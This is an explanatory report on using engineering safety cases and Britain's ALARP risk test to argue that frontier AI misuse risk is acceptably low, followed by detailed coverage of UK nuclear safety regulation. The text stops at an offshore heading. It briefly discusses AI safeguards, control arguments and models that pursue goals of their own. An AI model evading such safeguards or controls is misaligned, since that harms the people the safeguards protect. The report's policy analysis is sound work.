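# Safety cases for claims that frontier AI misuse risk is acceptably low

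## What is a safety case, and what would one claim about AI misuse?

A safety case is an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways write them, and a regulator must approve the argument before licensing the facility to be built or run. In Britain the operator normally also argues that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Since 2024 researchers, governments and some companies have taken up safety cases for the most capable AI models. Such a case would have to show, among other things, that criminals, terrorists and other malicious users will get little dangerous help from the model.

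### Hazards, risks and the parts of a case

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* gives the example of a physical barrier, which minimises the risk but leaves the hazard in place. For instance, a fence around a pond in a nursery school's garden makes a drowning much less likely, but the pond is still a hazard. Some risk remains because a member of staff may leave the gate open, and engineers call this the residual risk. The duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

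*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The table applies these four parts to the pond and, in the last column, to the AI model in the paper's illustrative sketch.

| Part | What it supplies | Nursery pond | AI model, after Buhl and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | The yearly chance of a drowning stays below an agreed figure | The yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million |
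| Arguments | Why the evidence is enough to meet the objectives | No child can reach the water unnoticed | The model lacks the capabilities that serious harm would require |
| Evidence | Observations that support the arguments | Fence measurements, inspection records | Test results, expert advice on danger levels, reports from outside testers |
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Under-fives, school hours, staff present | Open to anyone with a free online account, until improvements exceed a stated allowance |

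The objectives concern outcomes, so a safety case has to explain why the developer's precautions make the system safe enough, not just list them. The developer also bears the burden of proof. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe enough.

Nobody can measure "safe enough" directly, so the author of a case breaks the top claim into smaller claims until each is modest enough for evidence to support. For the pond, the result might look like this:

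- **Top claim:** the garden is safe enough for under-fives during school hours.
  - The pond is the only open water in the garden. *Evidence: a survey of the grounds.*
  - A child cannot reach the pond alone.
    - A child cannot climb the fence or squeeze through it. *Evidence: measurements of its height and gaps.*
    - A child cannot open the gate. *Evidence: the height of the latch, monthly tests of the spring.*
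  - If a child gets in anyway, an adult will arrive in time. *Evidence: the staff rota, a timed drill.*

A sceptical parent can now say exactly which line they doubt. For instance, the drill may prove little if the staff knew it was coming. The line about other open water is the easiest to forget, but without it even a perfect fence is not enough, because there may be a full water butt behind the shed.

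Goal Structuring Notation presents the same tree as a diagram. Claims (called goals) go in rectangles, the strategy for splitting a claim goes in a parallelogram, and references to evidence go at the bottom. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim, and the diagram shows these connections. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. It also shows how a neat diagram can hide a missing step. In one published template for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough to support the claim.

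### How the idea reached AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach, because a company could comply with the rules without examining the safety of its plant as a whole. Safety cases made the operator responsible for working out what could go wrong.

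In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI, citing its use in six British industries. They proposed that a developer split the vague claim that its systems "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes and then argue against each. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use such cases. They prefer safety cases to fixed rules because AI changes quickly, experts have little confidence about which precautions work, and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. They concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases make industries safer, although most practitioners think they do.

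Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers adopted the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers took only the argument made at release, whereas in established practice the case is developed alongside the system from first design to retirement. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. Buhl and colleagues had briefly described a safety case as a living document. The criticism is especially relevant to misuse, because some of the most useful precautions are taken early in development. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable defences available, and a developer cannot easily do this once the model exists.

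A safety case about AI misuse also blurs the distinction engineers have historically kept between safety cases and security cases, which deal with deliberate attack. Malicious users may study a model's precautions for weeks, share the weak points online and return with ways around them. Evidence that a precaution worked last month therefore counts for less than it would for a fence that keeps toddlers out of a pond.

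A safety case covers a single system in a single setting, whereas the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish are company-wide policies. A framework is typically a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will add certain protections. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whoever writes a safety case may argue that the model stays below every danger level in the company's framework, but must then defend those levels and explain why a model just beneath them is safe enough to release. A company could keep every commitment in its framework and still have no safety case if nobody had shown that the commitments were sufficient.

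### The claim about misuse

For misuse, the top claim would run roughly as follows:

> With its safeguards, this model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm per year through a stated route.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defends a longer version of this claim on behalf of an imaginary developer.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and counts tools and permissions among the things that shift it. A safety case for a model that only answers questions would therefore not automatically apply to the same model once it can run code.

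Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes misuse, where the user supplies the harmful aim, from cases where a model pursues goals of its own. Misuse doesn't require a malfunction, because a model that follows instructions faithfully will follow harmful ones too unless something stops it.

The "stated route" comes from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what means, and with what skills and resources. The *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, builds each threat model from an actor, a method and a target, such as a person without technical training who finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues concerns people with little relevant experience and less than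 $30,000.

"Expected harm" is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The word "adds" refers to uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, that comes from access to the model. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 200 people if it succeeded. Without the model, the group has a 1% chance of success, so the expected harm is two deaths a year. If the model raises that chance to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to three deaths a year, and the uplift is one. The developer's claim is only about this increase, not the two deaths a year expected without the model.

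Developers look for uplift with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, or help people do, in a dangerous field. Some are automated tests of the model alone. Others, called uplift studies, compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only, say, an internet search. Safeguards are measures to keep users from getting dangerous help: training the model to refuse, separate programs called classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks, and account bans. A safeguard evaluation tests how much effort it takes to get harmful help despite them.

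How much risk a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same term for everything that language models add to a world without them, which can be far larger. The narrower comparison is defensible, since withholding a model prevents little if an equally helpful one can be downloaded for free. But it allows risk to build up over successive releases. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5% over what was available before, each safety case can report a small increase, while the total risk rises by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this slippery slope, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the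 cumulative trend as well as each release.

The top claim then breaks down much as the pond's did. In the 2025 example, the developer argues that the model could raise the risk significantly only by helping novices along the stated route; that the safeguards, together with a policy of continued testing and repair, keep the risk on that route below the limit; and that the safeguards will stay in place. The first claim corresponds to the pond's line about other open water. It alone has to establish that experts gain little and that no other method of attack matters, and the only evidence listed for it is expert assessment of the capability evaluations.

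There is also no agreed figure for the "stated amount". Buhl and colleagues use the example of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues uses a 0.1% chance, over a period of deployment, of a catastrophe that causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If that period is a year, the second threshold allows a probability ten thousand times higher. Both figures are only examples, but evidence that meets the second could fall far short of the first.

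### Three families of argument

The simplest defence of the claim is that the model cannot help enough to matter, which is called an inability argument. The AI Security Institute observes that developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability evaluations to show that a model is safe. To make it explicit, developers pick the easiest actions on each route to harm, design test tasks that stand in for them, and show that the model fails even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it. The argument weakens as models improve, because when a result is close to the danger level, both the tests and the level itself are open to doubt. This has already happened in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological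 weapons.

A developer in that position can argue instead that safeguards stop the help from reaching the wrong people, or make it so laborious to extract that few will persist. The 2025 example makes this argument, which still needs inability claims for the routes that the safeguards do not cover. The 2024 paper sorts arguments into inability, control (outside measures prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the model reliably behaves well) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). The safeguards argument spans two of these categories, because a classifier that blocks an answer belongs under control, while a model's trained refusal is closer to trustworthiness. The scheme has to cover models that misbehave on their own as well as users who misuse them.

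The remaining family of arguments is that some misuse will get through but society can absorb it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Examples include repairing software flaws faster and having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. Such measures support the top claim by lowering an attacker's chance of success or the damage a successful attack does. They matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. Tse and colleagues therefore make society's resilience part of the threshold for release, so whether the same model is acceptable might change from year to year.

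This is the hardest of the three to support. Bengio and colleagues find that many resilience measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, and most of them depend on hospitals, software maintainers and governments, over which an AI developer has little control. Openness can also help defenders, who may study and adapt the same model, but it lowers the risk only if they move faster than attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours more work on resilience, but as a reinforcement for controlling the risk at its source, not a replacement.

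## When is a risk as low as reasonably practicable?

### Edwards v National Coal Board

A case about a fatal rockfall fixed the meaning of "reasonably practicable". Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, died when a mass of material fell on him from the side of an underground roadway. A slippery fossilised tree had left a hidden weakness in the wall, and nobody had propped that stretch with timber. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner's only defence was to prove that this had not been reasonably practicable.

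The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that the wall had looked strong and firm. It also argued that if it had to prop this roadway, it would have to prop every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument because only some roadways needed support and the Board had never worked out which. Lord Justice Asquith said that, before the accident, the Board should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". A mine owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

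The burden of proof falls on the duty-holder because Parliament wrote the law as a duty to make the place safe, with reasonable practicability as an exception that the owner has to establish. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which covers most British workplaces, keeps this arrangement, so an employer on trial must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An operator that has never done the weighing therefore has nothing to put before the court, even if the result might have favoured it. The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety, treats as the same test as ALARP.

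### The three regions

Edwards left open whether some risks are too high to take at all and others too small to need reducing. HSE set both limits after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can, whereas accepting a risk means being content to leave it as it is.

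HSE extended the scheme to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The figures are guidelines for one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The operator may run the risk if it is ALARP |
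| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Regulators do not usually press for more |

For comparison, HSE's 1988 document put the yearly risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and at about 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home. The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. People generally accept much less risk when others impose it on them than when they take it themselves.

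These calculations use a hypothetical person, such as HSE's example of a child who is always at home in the house nearest to the hazard. The limits are therefore the same whether one family or a whole town lives beside the plant, and regulators treat accidents that kill many people at once separately.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, distinguishes the regions from the test of whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The legal duty applies to a risk of any size. A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable, because no affordable precaution would bring it below the limit. An operator can also be in breach over a risk of one in ten million if it has left out a cheap precaution. The duty remains below the broadly acceptable line, although the regulator turns its attention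 elsewhere. HSE's 1988 document was less strict, since it allowed for risks so small that no further precaution was necessary.

### The test in order

Operators make most decisions without a calculation. They first compare their precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that the regulator recognises as normally enough to satisfy the law for that kind of hazard. Officially approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, then published standards and guidance from other bodies, and finally unwritten industry customs. Starting with good practice saves operators work, because the people who established it will have considered its costs and the risk that remains.

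HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors that good practice differs from best practice, so a few employers' higher standards do not bind the rest. A practice that everyone in the industry follows is not necessarily good practice. Good practice is not itself law, so an operator can do something different, but it must show that its alternative controls the risk at least as well.

Complex plants and new technologies often have no established practice that covers all their risks. HSE expects the operator to follow whatever practice applies and then work from first principles. ONR asks what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. The operator lists the options, starting with the safest and including partial measures and combinations. Removing a hazard ranks above reducing it, which ranks above controlling it. For instance, replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that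 doesn't burn is better than installing sprinklers.

The operator then compares the cost of each measure with its benefit. It counts only its own costs, which are those of buying and installing the equipment, running it, training staff, and any output lost because of the measure. An oil company cannot count the value of oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform, because it can pump that oil later, but it can count the cost of the delay. Nor can an operator argue that it cannot afford a measure, because HSE holds every firm to the same standard regardless of its finances. The benefits include the deaths, injuries and illnesses prevented among workers and the public, and sometimes the avoided costs of evacuation and decontamination.

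In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure fails if it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP the presumption runs the other way, and the operator must adopt each measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. It may decline only if:

> cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE's rules of thumb for the disproportion factor go back to its evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. A measure that brings the public £10,000 worth of safety might therefore be compulsory at any cost up to £20,000 at a low-risk plant and up to £100,000 at a high-risk one.

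The regulators don't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument that a risk is ALARP. An operator cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering, or to depart from relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. In most cases, ONR doesn't expect a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis is mainly useful for deciding on extra precautions once the operator has met good practice and brought the risk below the upper limit.

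Whether a risk is ALARP can also change over time. A new technique may make a precaution cheap enough to be required, or new evidence may show that a hazard is worse than previously thought. An old plant may lawfully run at a higher risk than a new one, because retrofitting equipment costs more than designing it in and the benefit lasts for fewer years. HSE tells its staff that even ALARP risks will sometimes lead to harm, and that this is uncomfortable but inescapable.

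### A worked example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion there could kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over those 25 years. HSE calculates the benefit of eliminating the risk by multiplying the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, then by the 1 in 4,000 chance of an explosion.

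| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

The explosion would do about £37 million worth of harm on these values, but it is so unlikely that preventing it is worth only £9,283. HSE judges that the disproportion factor is unlikely to be more than 10, even for an accident this serious. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

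The money values date from 2003. The largest, the value of preventing a fatality, is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £13 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1.3 million to prevent one expected death. HSE's figure also includes lost output and medical costs. Officials raise such values as the country grows richer, and the Department for Transport's equivalent for road deaths, one of HSE's original sources, passed £2 million in the early 2020s. If the value of preventing a fatality rose to £2 million and the other values in the table rose in proportion, the benefit would be about £14,000 and the ceiling about £140,000.

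The estimated likelihood of the explosion matters much more. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000 a year, the 2003 ceiling would rise from £93,000 to £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects the operator to allow for this before rejecting a measure. A new pressure-relief system that eliminated the risk for £200,000 would cost about 21 times the benefit, more than twice the limit of 10. But a threefold error could reverse that result, so the company would have a compelling reason to refuse only if it had already used cautious estimates.

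HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats £1 million as an obviously proportionate sum to spend on preventing an explosion capable of killing 150 people, but this seems obvious only because the example leaves out the explosion's probability. If the explosion were as unlikely as the one at the chemical plant, preventing the deaths would be worth about £50,000. Even with a factor of 10, the ceiling would be about £500,000, and the company could refuse to spend the £1 million.

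The rule for choosing between measures also favours safety. Suppose the chemical company could halve the risk for £20,000 or eliminate it for £80,000. Halving it costs about four times the benefit and eliminating it costs about nine times, so both are within a limit of 10 times the benefit. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation and requires the one that leaves the least risk, so the company must spend the £80,000. If the company could instead count only the extra cost and benefit of eliminating the risk rather than halving it, it would compare £60,000 with £4,640. The cost would then be about 13 times the benefit, and the company could refuse to eliminate the risk.

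HSE's example leaves out discounting, which gives money less weight the further in the future it falls. The 2003 rules discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year but safety benefits by no more than 1.5%. At those rates, £1,000 of maintenance due in 25 years counts as £423 today, whereas a £1,000 safety benefit in the same year counts as £689. HSE's reason for the difference is that people value safety more as their living standards rise.

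### What counts as gross

One objection to the test is that nobody has defined "gross". If a measure at the chemical plant cost £50,000, about five times its benefit, the company would have to adopt it under a factor of 10 but could refuse it under a factor of 3. Neither Parliament nor the courts have settled which factor applies, and the rules of thumb don't specify the boundary between low and high risk.

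HSE has several reasons for leaving the meaning of "gross disproportion" to judgement. The courts ultimately decide what the law requires, and they have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. HSE also thinks the disproportion factor should rise with the risk to each person and the severity of a possible accident, but it has not found a formula that would do this in every case. Goals that require judgement also let operators find their own methods, though HSE concedes that this makes decisions harder. Finally, a bias towards safety gives some protection against errors in the estimates, which can lead to more deaths when the risk is large.

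That last reason explains why there should be a margin, but not why operators should have to guess its size. HSE suggests checking what factor others have applied to the same kind of hazard or in the same industry. This may help the owner of a chemical plant, but a new industry has no past decisions to consult. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* lists the guidance on gross disproportion among the things the nuclear regulator might refine.

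There is some doubt about whether gross disproportion belongs in the test. Judges introduced it, and the 1974 Act doesn't mention it. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view only requires an employer to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts.

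### The Fingleton review

The most prominent recent criticism is the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The British government had asked the Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, how to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. The Taskforce concluded that the nuclear industry and its regulators had turned ALARP into a demand for ever-lower risk, concentrating on "as low as" and neglecting "reasonably practicable".

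Its main numerical example is the radiation dose below which ONR stops pressing for improvements to protect the public. ONR starts from the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year. It assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying, and that the risk falls in proportion at lower doses. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The 0.02 millisievert figure is not a legal limit, but the Taskforce found that operators and inspectors treat it as a target.

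The Taskforce also described the British review of a Hitachi-GE reactor design. Some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original layout after much delay and expense. In the same review, the company added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

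These cases are better evidence that people misapplied the test than that the test is wrong. The Taskforce calls the proposed changes to the fuel pool grossly disproportionate, so the existing test would have ruled them out if properly applied. It also found that most operators defend their decisions with qualitative arguments, seldom calculate costs, and often add a precaution because this seems easier than arguing with the regulator. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for proportionate earthquake precautions at a new facility, it saved about £94 million. This supports the Taskforce's call for more cost-benefit analysis, but does less to justify removing the bias towards safety.

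The Taskforce nevertheless recommended removing the word "grossly". Its proposed regulations would require proportionate measures, considering the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. Decision-makers would also consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* describes this as an attempt to implement Lord Mance's view. The change would probably matter most for larger risks. According to the Taskforce, nuclear practice already uses a factor of about 1 for risks at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, where a measure can be rejected once its costs exceed its benefits, and a factor of 10 at the upper limit.

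Under a separate recommendation, ministers would direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. That would be close to HSE's looser position of 1988, and operators could usually stop reducing a risk once it was broadly acceptable.

The UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed plan was more cautious about replacing the term "grossly disproportionate". *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) promised to define the term in legislation instead. Ministers planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year, while keeping the present level of protection. The test is easily confused, and the plan itself reverses it by saying that employers must act provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, when it should compare the cost to the benefit. Ministers also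 promised that an expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear industry should interpret the three regions. The regions and the legal dose limits would stay.

*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, questions how far the reforms would change nuclear safety law and how much they might reduce regulatory independence.

The regulators have acted on the parts they control. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced nine principles for applying ALARP, agreed with government and industry. In July, ONR began consulting on a revision of the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the final version is due in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). It has also issued revised guidance intended to make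 safety cases clearer and more proportionate (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026), and has reminded inspectors in a policy that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice.

The government has been slower. The Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, as reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). By the end of September, some of the promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

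## How do nuclear, offshore and rail operators make their case?

The ALARP test determines when an operator may stop adding precautions, but not how the operator shows it has reached that point. Britain's nuclear, offshore and rail industries show this in different ways. Rail companies stopped writing full safety cases in 2006 and now mainly make safety arguments for individual changes to the railway.

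| | Nuclear | Offshore oil and gas | Rail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the case | The company that holds the site licence | The operator of a production platform, or the owner of a drilling rig or other non-production installation | Train companies and track managers |
| Who must be satisfied | The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | HSE and the energy secretary, acting jointly | The Office of Rail and Road, plus an independent assessor for significant changes |
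| What prompts a revision | Modifications, incidents, ageing, new knowledge, and a full review about every ten years | Material changes, and a thorough review at least every five years | Substantial changes to the business, and renewal at least every five years |

### Nuclear: a case for every stage

A company needs a licence from ONR to install or operate a nuclear reactor. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to these licences (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026), and three of them govern the safety case. Condition 23 requires the company to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and to derive its operating rules from that case. These rules are the limits within which staff must run the plant. Condition 14 covers the company's arrangements for producing cases, and condition 15 covers its arrangements for reviewing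 them. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), the regulator can also require a company to get its approval or consent before taking a particular step.

Nuclear operators revise the safety case at each stage of a plant's life. According to *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, designers use an early case mostly to identify the main hazards and state what they intend to prove later. Before construction, the company must show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives. Before start-up, it must show that the plant as built meets them too. Further versions cover operation, the removal of fuel and demolition. ONR expects an adequate case before each new stage begins, since a dangerous layout is much easier to correct on a drawing than after construction.

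A typical case is a pyramid of documents. The report at the top describes the plant, its main hazards, the protection against them and the risk that remains. Beneath it are more detailed reports, then the calculations, test results, and maintenance and training records. One claim might be that the fuel will stay intact, and so contain its radioactive products, both in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. ONR wants a clear trail from each claim to its evidence, but tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

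The company must also derive operating limits, maintenance schedules, training requirements and emergency plans from the pyramid. If staff don't follow them, the argument no longer describes the real plant. The company must therefore update the case as it modifies equipment, learns from incidents or discovers that a component is ageing faster than expected. It must also account for changes outside the site, such as a new hazard nearby. At the ten-year review, the company compares the whole plant with current standards and looks at least ten years ahead. If it finds a serious problem, it must act without waiting for the review to finish.

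### The nuclear numbers

Inspectors judge a case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, expectations that mostly have no legal force of their own. The current edition dates from 2014 and was revised in 2020. In July 2026, ONR published a draft replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*.

The principles turn the three regions of risk into figures that engineers can compare with their calculations. The upper figure, the basic safety level, marks the edge of the unacceptable region. The lower one, called the basic safety objective in the 2014 edition, marks the point below which ONR stops spending time on a risk. For any one person's chance of dying in a radiation accident, the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For accidents at a site that would eventually kill 100 people or more, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Buhl and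 colleagues also used 1 in 10 million in their illustrative AI case, but for 1,000 deaths.

ONR also limits how often accidents at one facility should expose someone outside the site to a given dose of radiation.

| Dose to a person off the site (millisieverts) | Basic safety level | Lower figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1 | Once a year | Once in 100 years |
| 1 to 10 | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
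| 10 to 100 | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Above 1,000 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

Each tenfold rise in dose cuts the permitted frequency by a factor of ten. On this scale, one accident that gives a person 500 millisieverts counts about the same as ten that give 50 each. The separate figures for 100 or more deaths cover accidents large enough to affect a whole region or the country.

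An old plant that exceeds a basic safety level may keep operating if its operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Two of the levels are legal dose limits, which the plant must always meet. When operators need to do a dangerous job, such as breaking into an old waste store, ONR won't let them justify the risk solely by averaging it over a longer period, because that could hide a short period of very high risk.

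In the draft, ONR renames the lower figure the "regulatory focus level" to discourage operators from treating it as a target, which the Fingleton review complained they were doing. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) also proposes raising the figure for routine public exposure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. By the reasoning that produced the old figure, the new one corresponds to a risk of five in a million a year, five times the usual boundary of the broadly acceptable region. ONR defends the change on practical grounds, citing the doses around existing and modern sites and how accurately they can be measured. It may change the framework again once the government's expert panel on tolerable risk reports.

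### Assuming the worst and counting the odds

Nuclear engineers support their cases with two kinds of analysis. In design-basis analysis, they suppose a fault has occurred and show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant's protection can handle it. In probabilistic safety analysis, they use the most realistic figures they can find to estimate how often each chain of failures will occur.

A hypothetical reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in ten years and has two diesel generators to power its cooling pumps. For the design-basis analysis, engineers assume the grid has failed and one generator won't start, then show that the other can cool the reactor alone. For the probabilistic analysis, they might find that each generator fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000, and the reactor will lose all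 power once in 100,000 years.

But the failures may not be independent. Suppose contaminated fuel stops both generators at once one time in 1,000. That alone would leave the reactor without power once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as independent failures would. The design-basis analysis wouldn't reveal this, because it assumed that one generator would work. The probabilistic analysis would reveal it only if somebody had thought of contaminated fuel and had a reasonable estimate of how often it occurs.

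For this reason ONR doesn't accept either method as a substitute for the other at the most hazardous plants. It also expects a third analysis, described in *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022), in which engineers study accidents that the plant's main protection can't handle, including any that could expose people off the site to more than 100 millisieverts. They look for further precautions and prepare emergency plans. They use the probabilistic analysis to help choose which accidents to study, then use what they learn about how those accidents unfold to update the probabilities.

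Operators then use the numbers as one part of a wider argument. In the pre-construction safety report for the UK EPR, the design used at Hinkley Point C, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the calculated risks with ONR's targets. It treats meeting the basic safety objectives as important support for the claim that the risk is ALARP, alongside other arguments in the same chapter. For the worst releases, ONR's draft requires the company to show either that the accident is physically impossible or that the plant's protection makes it extremely unlikely. The company must support the second claim with both kinds of analysis.

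### Shorter cases

In June 2026, ONR issued *Safety cases*, which replaced two earlier guides. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce had found that safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for nuclear projects often ran to tens of thousands of pages. Companies and regulators had passed much of the assessment work to consultants, who had little incentive to keep it simple. The Taskforce worried that people could no longer pick out the important hazards among the detail. ONR said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* that it wanted cases to return to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run their plants safely.

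A safety case that nobody uses is a safety problem as well as a waste of money. An RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the operators at the base that flew the Nimrod didn't know that its original safety case existed. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now tells inspectors that the people who run and maintain a plant should help write its safety case.

Under the guide, a safety case should still cover every significant fault in every mode of operation, which makes it hard to keep short. ONR's solution is to make the top report readable on its own, put the detail in supporting documents, and match the depth of analysis to the risk. This will help only if companies believe that the regulator will accept less. One operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator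 wouldn't like it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

### Offshore: the lesson of Piper Alpha

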